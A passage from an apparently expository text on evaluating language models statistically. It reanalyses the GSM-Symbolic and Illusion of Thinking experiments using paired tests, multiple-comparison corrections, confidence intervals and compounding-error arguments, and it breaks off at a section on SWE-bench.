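A model can also score well because it has already seen the questions. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021, so its test problems may be in the training data of later models. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this had inflated their scores by giving models the same problems with new names and numbers. Most scores fell, and the researchers concluded that the models were not really reasoning. Two other teams have since reanalysed the experiment, and both found much weaker evidence of a decline.

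### A hundred problems with new numbers

In one GSM8K problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls the tube holds (the answer is 14). Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 such problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables and adding conditions, for example that the answer must be a whole number. They then filled in random values 50 times, which produced 50 new sets of the 100 problems, or 5,000 variants, each solvable by the same steps as its original.

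They tested 25 models, from a small version of Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every prompt contained eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. On average, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals. In a further test, the researchers added a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The percentages of correct answers for six of the models were:

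| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

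Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Adding clauses that affected the answer, such as a second price change in a problem about phone calls, lowered most models' scores. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one extra clause and 44.8% with two, while o1-preview's stayed above 92%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match each problem to solutions in their training data and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". This is a claim about how models produce their answers, and most of the evidence for it consists of differences between scores. A difference needs explaining only if it is larger than chance would produce.

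### How much scores would vary by chance

In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues reanalysed the published scores. They first examined the spread between sets of variants, which Mirzadeh's team had found striking. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score will vary by chance alone with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18. The real spread was narrower because every set used the same templates, and templates that a model always or never solves don't add to the variation.

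Mirzadeh's team also reported that scores varied more as problems got harder, and took this as a sign of pattern matching. The ICLR Blogposts team pointed out that scores near 50% vary most by chance, so the spread should grow as scores fall towards that level. Chance may not explain all of the spread, because on problems with one extra clause, five models had standard deviations above 5 points, which is the most that 100 independent answers would produce on average.

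In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that an ideal reasoner's answers wouldn't vary at all, because it would solve either every version of a problem or none, depending on whether it understood the problem. Yet Gemma 2 9B solved some versions and failed others even when only the names changed. This shows that Gemma is not an ideal reasoner, but people make careless mistakes too. Mirzadeh's team believe people would make very few on problems this easy, though they didn't test any people. They also ran nearly all the models at a temperature of zero, where, as noted earlier, a slight change in probability can switch an answer from always right to always wrong.

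Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% on the original problems to 82.1% on the variants. Mirzadeh's team compared the model's 50 scores on the variants with 88% as if that figure were exact, which makes the fall about 12 standard errors. But the 88% comes from only 100 problems and has a standard error of more than 3 points. Accounting for that uncertainty reduces the fall to 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

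The ICLR Blogposts team used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would divide the right and wrong answers between two groups at least as unevenly as observed. They found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better. Even this count is doubtful, because the published table appears to contain a copying mistake. It gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores on the variants as the versions trained to follow instructions, although the scores on the originals differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama.

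Many small declines can together be evidence that models in general did worse. Models from one family tend to behave alike, so the team formed two groups of seven models, one with the largest model from each family and one with the smallest. They applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each group, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the falls outweigh the rises. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance, was 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. The team called this weak evidence of a decline.

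### Comparing each problem with its own variants

Fisher's test ignores which problem each answer belongs to. This wastes information, because a template that is difficult in its original form is also difficult in its variants. Comparing each original with its own variants removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty between templates.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of this kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a threshold of one standard deviation when they wrote about the decline. That is too lenient, because if the original problems were just one more set drawn from the same templates, their score would still be more than one standard deviation above the variants' average about a sixth of the time. With a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, nine of the 22 declines still count, including the doubtful one for Gemma 7B.

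Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, made the comparison properly. They reran 20 of the 25 models, all with publicly available weights, and fitted a mixed-effects model to each one's answers:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u_t

p is the chance of a correct answer to a problem from template t, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The random intercept u_t raises or lowers the odds for every problem from template t according to how easy that template is. The method treats the templates as a sample from a larger population, which guards against the fixed-effect fallacy described earlier. β₁ measures how much worse the language model does on variants than on originals from equally difficult templates.

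Phi-2's odds of solving a variant were 0.23 times its odds of solving the original problem. If it had an 80% chance of solving the original (odds of 4 to 1), it would have about a 48% chance of solving a variant. To calculate p-values, Długosz and colleagues refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of the templates, and counted how often the effect changed direction.

In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average decline across all 20 was 5.3 points. Eight of the declines were significant. Długosz and colleagues emphasise how few this is compared with the original claim, but chance alone would produce only about one significant result among 20 models. A non-significant result also does not mean that a model did equally well on the original problems and the variants. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell by 7.1 points, and the 95% confidence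 interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.07, which includes both no decline and a decline as steep as Phi-2's.

The agreement among 19 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to be easier than a typical variant, nearly every model would score higher on them.

The rerun's scores also differed from those in the original experiment, by as much as 27 points on the variants. Gemma 7B's score fell by 0.3 points, where Mirzadeh's team had reported a fall of 24.4, and Llama 3 8B's fell by 7.6 points, where they had reported a rise of 13.6. Two of the four significant differences in the first reanalysis therefore disappeared or reversed. Długosz's team suspect that the developers had updated the models, or that small details of the prompts differed.

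The models in the rerun all have at most 27 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Długosz's team also left out the problems with irrelevant clauses.

### Two models and a thousand shared items

Comparing like with like is just as useful when the question is which of two models is better. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 items right and model B gets 83%. If each model had answered a different 1,000 items, the standard error of the gap would be

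√(0.80 × 0.20/1000 + 0.83 × 0.17/1000) ≈ 0.017

The gap of 3 points is then 1.7 standard errors, which chance would match or exceed about 8% of the time. But suppose they answered the same items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 40 |
| A wrong | 70 | 130 |

The 890 items on which the models had the same result can't show which is better. On the other 110, only B was right 70 times and only A was right 40 times. If the models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin flip. The counts differ by 30, which is 2.9 times the standard error of √110, or about 10.5. Chance would produce a difference at least that large only about six times in a thousand. This is McNemar's test, one of several paired tests in a free program that Chandrahas wrote for comparing language models (*evalci*, 2026). Miller recommends a nearly identical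 calculation, which takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item (1, 0 or −1) and finds the standard error of the average difference.

Pairing helps because models tend to miss the same items. If A's mistakes were unrelated to B's, one would be right and the other wrong on about 300 of the 1,000 items, and the paired gap would again be 1.7 standard errors.

The same figures show how many items a test needs. Miller's formula for the number of items is

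n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

where δ is the difference to be detected and v is the variance of the difference on a single item. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 to 80% power. In the example, v is 0.109, so detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 950 shared items. With separate items v would be 0.301, and each model would have to answer about 2,600.

Part of v comes from randomness in the models' answers, and testers can reduce it by having each model answer every item several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap that a test of 198 items can detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when the models answer each item ten times instead of once. Further answers help less and less, because they can't reduce the variation from one item to another.

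All of this assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 1,000 items were ten variants each of 100 templates, and each model always had the same result on all ten variants of a template. The 110 disagreements would then amount to only 11, split 7 to 4, and the gap would be just 0.9 standard errors. Real cases usually lie somewhere between these extremes. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group of related items before squaring them:

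SE = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²)

Here s_ic is the score on item i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. Deviations within a group partly cancel out if they are unrelated, but add up and make the standard error larger if they are all in the same direction. Miller calculated that the clustered standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times the ordinary one. The effect is greater for the GSM8K variants. Gemma 2 9B scored 79.1% on 5,000 variants, with an ordinary standard error of 0.6 points, but the clustered one is about 2.8, judging by how much the model's score varied between sets.

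### Many comparisons and small tests

A 5% threshold allows one false alarm in 20 tests on average, so a researcher who tests 20 models needs a stricter one. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too high. When Długosz and colleagues applied it to their 20 models, Phi-2 passed easily. Phi-3.5-mini came next, but its p-value of 0.013 was well above 0.05/19 (0.0026), so only Phi-2's decline remained statistically significant.

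Whether to report one decline or eight depends on the claim. The corrected figure of one is appropriate for naming the models that got worse. The claim that models of this kind tend to do worse doesn't require any single model to pass the corrected test, so the eight results below 5% are relevant evidence for it. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because the results rely on the same original problems.

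The problem grows quickly on leaderboards, where six models make 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests of four equally good models. Without a correction, at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. In real results from six models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. Model B's lead of 2.9 standard errors in the example above would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs.

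Chandrahas examined a published ranking of nine models on the MMLU benchmark and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after Holm's correction. One was the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat them as independent samples. Results for each question might have shown that some of these three gaps were significant.

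Small tests can also make the usual confidence interval unreliable. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, or CLT, by which averages of many independent measurements are approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show that this approximation can be very poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets 19 out of 20 items right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. In simulated tests of 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller tests.

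One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy p for which the measured score is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Because this standard error uses p rather than the measured score, it doesn't shrink to zero for a perfect score as the usual one does. The interval is 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. The other is a Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. For 20 out of 20, it gives 84% to 99.9%. In the simulations, both kinds of interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

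Clustered standard errors also failed on small tests, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups of items did well at every size. The main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution the Bayesian methods assume, which favoured those methods somewhat. But when Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

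### What could have lowered the scores

A significant decline can still have several causes. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination. Another possibility is that the new numbers made the sums harder.

The ICLR Blogposts team found signs of this in the template about toys. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original problem, which used 62 and 14. The team measured how well two models added numbers of different lengths, then estimated, for this template only, how often each model would get all three sums in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones, a gap nearly as large as the model's whole decline. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was less than one point.

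Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the variants were larger overall than those in the original problems. They scored each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy problem scores 5.1, and a variant with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total scores 7.4. On that variant, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 added the first three numbers to get 158 (the sum is 148), subtracted 238 from it, and answered that the problem was impossible. The wrong sum was an arithmetic mistake, but the reversed subtraction looks more like a failure to follow the problem.

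When Długosz's team added this score to their statistical model, four of the eight declines were no longer significant. They conclude that larger numbers explain several of the declines in part or in full. That is plausible for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no decline. Gemma 2B's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. Variants tend to have larger numbers, so the effect of number size is hard to separate from the effect of using a variant. Adding the score therefore makes the estimated effect of using a variant less certain, and a decline can stop being significant even if larger numbers don't explain it.

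Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors and thought them unimportant. They checked the equations that the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions, and 98.9% were correct on GSM8K problems and 98.3% on the variants. Over four steps, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points. The model's score fell by 7.9 points in their results but by only 3.4 in the rerun, so arithmetic errors could account for about a quarter of the first decline or more than half of the second.

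The most informative test was to have a computer do the arithmetic. Długosz's team asked the eight models with significant declines to write a short Python program for each problem, and ran the programs. With the original prompt, Phi-2 had solved 60% of the original problems and 39.7% of the variants. With the simpler of two programming prompts, it solved 63% and 66.6%. If Phi-2 had done well on the original problems only by memorizing them, writing programs should not have raised its score on the variants to the same level. Poor arithmetic explains the pattern better, although Phi-2 also left many questions unanswered with the original prompt, which may have contributed.

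With the original prompt, the size of the numbers made no clear difference for Gemma 2 9B or the mathematics model Mathstral. Both models' scores fell by a statistically significant amount with that prompt but not with any of four others, and Długosz's team suggest that the models were repeating patterns from their training data. This is weak evidence, because a significant drop and a non-significant one may be close in size. For example, Gemma 2 9B's score fell by 7.9 points with the original prompt and by 5.5 with a reworded one.

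Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers, but this doesn't show whether models were remembering answers or struggling with harder arithmetic. If only the names change, a remembered answer is still correct and the sums are no harder. A better test would be to count how often a wrong answer to a variant is the right answer to the original problem. If a model keeps giving the original answer of 14 when the tube now holds 90 balls, it is probably remembering.

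### Clauses that don't affect the answer

In the first reanalysis, the decline with irrelevant clauses was still significant for every model by Fisher's test. In both groups of seven, the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.016, the lowest possible for seven models. Larger numbers can't explain the decline, since GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the ordinary variants but only 63.1% when they contained an irrelevant clause.

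Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the bill. But school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model trained on them may have learned to assume that every number matters. Pupils might assume the same. The ICLR Blogposts team suggested telling the models that some of the information might be irrelevant. If their scores recovered, the models had been able to tell which information was relevant but had assumed that all of it was.

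Mirzadeh's team tried something similar with worked examples, showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause before asking about the version that had it. This didn't help Llama 3 8B, but some models that were worse at ordinary problems improved a good deal. The team concluded that examples can't easily fix the weakness, but this is true of only some of the models they tested.

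Some of the clauses may also be ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, which counts all ten of each, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Mirzadeh's team didn't give these problems to people, so nobody knows how many would have done the same.

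## Apple's puzzle experiments and the replies to them

Mirzadeh's team had tested models on problems the models might already have seen. In June 2025 several of the same researchers, now part of a team at Apple, tried to avoid this by using puzzles that a program can generate at any size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, even for reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Newspapers covered the result, and Marcus's post about it became the most widely read in his newsletter's history. Critics soon pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution.

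### Four puzzles that can grow

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

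The models had to write out every move. A program then simulated the moves and gave credit only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. For some tests they added OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

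On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy was near zero from 8 disks upwards, though a score of zero out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which they failed, even though they were far below the token limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

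Shojaee and colleagues also reported that on small puzzles, models often kept going after they found the answer. In their printed example, Claude solved the two-disk puzzle and went over the solution six more times. But in part of its output, Claude considered a possible typo in the prompt, which it read as leaving disk 2 out of the goal. If the prompt did leave out disk 2, some of the extra checking was reasonable.

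### What a small error rate does to a long list

To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the other N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need

2^N − 1

moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p^(2^N − 1). This is the compounding-error argument from the section on proofs, and it gives these chances of a flawless solution:

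| Disks | Moves | One error in 100 moves | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 3.8% |

Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves one size 81% of the time should solve the next four sizes about 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's error rate per move stays the same. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that Shojaee's team should have compared their results with such a curve.

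The curve fits DeepSeek-R1's results at the point where the model failed. R1 solved 8 disks 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about one error in 150 moves. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so the same error rate gives a success rate of 18.2% squared, or 3.3%. A model with that success rate would fail all of 25 attempts more than 40% of the time, so R1's score of zero at 9 disks needs no further explanation.

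Other results fit the simple formula less well. At 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 50. A model that averaged one mistake every 50 moves would solve 5 disks only 53% of the time, but Claude with reasoning solved them almost every time. Models that got past move 100 with 10 disks also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12. So the error rate per move seems to change with the size of the puzzle, which the formula doesn't allow for.

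*A model of errors in transformers* describes a 2026 experiment that separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. The puzzle always had 10 disks, and the researchers varied how many of the opening moves they asked for. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be wrong. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, but it followed the curve the researchers expected from an accumulation of small random errors.

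Shojaee and colleagues answered a related objection, that randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures, by running R1 at a temperature of zero. It failed at 8 disks, one disk earlier than before. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but the model can still make mistakes without it. The earlier failure is not surprising, since a model that succeeds 18% of the time with random sampling will usually fail at a temperature of zero.

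It is also less surprising than it seems that supplying the algorithm didn't help. If a model already knows the method but makes a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, telling it the method again won't help. Shojaee's team repeated the test on Checker Jumping, where models were less likely to know the method. But the algorithm they supplied was a search that tries the possible moves in turn and backs up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution.

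Compounding errors can't explain the failures on the short puzzles, though. At R1's error rate on the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model would get through 11 moves without a mistake 93% of the time. Yet models failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, and Claude usually broke a rule by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. Models may also do better on the Tower of Hanoi because it needs no search. A solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

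### The reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which was written by Claude Opus. Lawsen later explained that it was meant as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), and The Decoder describes it as a joke full of errors. Many people took it for a serious rebuttal, and other researchers later cited it. Its objections still need checking one by one, because a joke can contain a sound argument.

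The first was that models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so the 64,000-token limit allows 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, which need 8,191 moves. For 15 disks a model would have to write about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. No model could have passed with 13 or more disks, however well it reasoned. Shojaee's team removed everything above 12 disks from a later version of their paper.

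But listing the moves for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. In an early draft of the reply, Lawsen calculated that the token limit allowed only around 7 disks, close to where the models failed, by assuming that they wrote out the full list of moves again at every step. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Khan and colleagues put the limit at 13 disks and wrote that this matched the reported failures, but the models failed at far fewer disks. Even if a model first used 20,000 tokens for reasoning, it would have had more than enough tokens left for 8 disks.

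Lawsen's second objection was that models cut their answers short to limit their length. In one output posted by a Twitter user, a model wrote that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". The scoring program would count such an answer as a failure, although the model may have been able to continue correctly. This is a real fault in the scoring, but one quoted output doesn't show how often it happened. The illegal moves near move 50 also show that many attempts had gone wrong well before the end. Counting how many failed attempts broke a rule and how many just stopped would settle the matter.

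This objection could also explain why the reasoning text shrank. Shojaee's team took the shrinking as a sign of a fundamental limit. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said instead that the models recognised that writing thousands of moves was a bad idea and looked for an alternative. Khan and colleagues compare this to a person who gives up on a hopeless task. The token counts are consistent with either account. A tester could tell the models to continue to the end whatever the length, a basic step in elicitation. If they then wrote more and solved the puzzles, they had stopped earlier by choice.

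### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's third objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three seats for all puzzles with more than three pairs of actors and agents. With three seats, nobody can get six or more pairs across without breaking the rules, so the models scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee's team later dropped these puzzles, but replied that their conclusion didn't depend on them because most models had already failed with three pairs.

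Lawsen overstated his case when he wrote that models scored zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was unsolvable. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, a solvable puzzle with five pairs and three seats. Without tools, the model failed and sometimes declared the puzzle "logically impossible". If a model says this about solvable puzzles, saying it about an unsolvable one does not show that it recognised the puzzle was unsolvable.

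In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each combination of pairs and seats. With four seats, it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs, the largest of which take nearly 200 crossings. It also easily solved the two-seat puzzles, which Shojaee's team had used for two and three pairs. The hardest puzzles had three seats and four or five pairs.

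The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back until everybody is across. No actor is separated from their agent, so the rule about other agents never matters. Shojaee and colleagues had a point when they wrote that a four-seat boat makes the puzzle a poor test of planning. Even so, Gemini wrote out without a mistake a list almost as long as the solution to 8 disks, so length alone doesn't make these models fail. The number of pairs is also a bad measure of difficulty. With five pairs and three seats, a model has to find one of very few ways across.

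### Accepting a program as the answer

To support a final objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gave no accuracy figures and admitted there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

The result is easy to believe, but writing a program shows only that a model can produce a correct method, while the original test measured whether it could carry the method out. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, adds that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are available on the web, so a model may only be retrieving one. He compares the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand so that the teacher, who already knows the answer, can find out whether they understand the method.

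Khan and colleagues ran a test that is harder to pass by retrieval. They let o4-mini and the older GPT-4o write and run Python programs for a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. Both models began with a flawed plan. GPT-4o submitted its invalid solution, while o4-mini ran a simulation, found the mistake, and switched to a plan that worked. These were single conversations, so they support only the claim that o4-mini can do this.

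Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools, since ordinary chatbots already have them. That is the right question for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. Shojaee and colleagues were asking what the model can work out by itself, which is also a fair question and may matter when there is no ready-made program to run. It is a mistake to use the result of one test to answer the other question.

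### Whether a machine may make mistakes

Marcus replied to seven objections. One was that people would also struggle to write out hundreds of moves. He agreed, but said that we build computers to do what people can't, and that calculators don't make arithmetic errors. He argued that because a simple program can solve the Tower of Hanoi, a supposedly more advanced system should at least follow a known procedure without error.

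Marcus's standard is reasonable for a tool, and the models clearly failed it. An accountant who needs 255 correct entries can't rely on a tool that gets one wrong. But the standard doesn't help to show whether the models were reasoning, because someone who understands the puzzle perfectly could easily slip once in 255 moves. Khan and colleagues regret that Shojaee's team tested no people, since human errors on the same task would have given readers a basis for comparison.

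Marcus was also right that output limits don't explain a failure at 8 disks, though he conceded that Shojaee's team should have dealt with the limits at larger sizes. His most useful reply is that users can't know in advance where a model will fail. A model that succeeds with 6 disks seems to have mastered the puzzle, but by 8 it has collapsed. For the Tower of Hanoi, users could make a rough forecast by measuring the success rate at two or three sizes and extending the curve. River Crossing is a better example for Marcus, since the same model can manage 100 pairs with one boat but struggle with five pairs in a different boat.

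### Giving the models less to write or remember

If the length of the answer caused the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, shorter answers should prevent them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 disks, though ten trials can't rule out an occasional success. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the puzzle did worse. They had trouble with only 4 disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

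This is good evidence that output limits aren't the explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also see it as evidence of a weakness in reasoning, but that doesn't follow, because all 255 moves still have to be right, and dividing them among several prompts doesn't stop errors from accumulating.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing whether slips or poor memory for the position had caused the earlier failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 worked on a simulated puzzle one move at a time. The software reported the new position after each move and blocked illegal moves, so a slip no longer ended the attempt. If slips or poor memory had been the cause, the models should have done better than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Instead, their performance collapsed at a smaller puzzle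 size.

In many of the failures, the models got stuck in loops. With 8 disks, models that returned to an earlier position repeated what they had done there about 40% of the time. That looks like a weakness in planning, but Su and colleagues ran each test only once. They also used the ordinary versions of the two models, so the experiment doesn't show how a reasoning model would have done. Their separate test of written solutions did include reasoning models. No answer in that test reached the 30,000-token limit, but accuracy still fell to near zero by 8 disks.

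*LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could identify the cause more directly. The prompt contains the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model writes down the resulting position after every move, so a tester can see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and recorded its effect wrongly. In a second condition, the model gets only the current position and makes a single move. If it is far more accurate in that condition, the long record of earlier moves is part of the problem.

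### What held up, and what checks would have caught

The fall in performance on the Tower of Hanoi was real. Two other teams found it at about the same number of disks, one using a model that Shojaee's team hadn't tested, and output limits can't explain it. The experiments refute any claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 could reliably carry out a few hundred steps without tools.

The results for River Crossing with six or more pairs and for the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks were worthless as evidence about models. The broader conclusion, that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning, never had enough support. It is close to an impossibility claim, and it rested on a handful of models, four puzzles and one way of answering. By October 2026, language models were finding algorithms that refuted conjectures in complexity theory. This shows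 that their failure to write out 32,767 moves in 2025 was a poor guide to what the technology could achieve, though it doesn't show that they can now write out those moves.

Simple checks before publication would have found most of the faults. In River Crossing with six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements. A short program can search them all almost instantly and show that the puzzle has no solution. Multiplying the number of moves by the tokens per move would have identified the other impossible sizes. Reading some of the failed answers would have shown whether models were breaking rules or stopping early, and plotting p^(2^N − 1) beside the scores would have shown how much of the collapse needed explaining.

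*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) builds the first two checks into a benchmark with 44 kinds of problem. The software skips any problem that has no solution and shrinks any whose answer might not fit within the token limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, for example, it uses at most 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which it estimates take 3,060 tokens before any reasoning. It also starts that puzzle from random positions, so the standard list of moves doesn't solve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged only 56% on the ten hardest kinds of problem. Across the whole benchmark, accuracy without tools dropped by 16.8% for GPT-5 and by 44% for its smallest version, GPT-5-nano.

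## Coding benchmarks compared with real software work

The evidence on whether language models can do a programmer's job seemed contradictory in 2025. That summer the best models solved about three quarters of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. In July the evaluation organisation METR reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI. A few months earlier, METR had found that the length of the software tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months.

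### How SWE-bench Verified scores a repair

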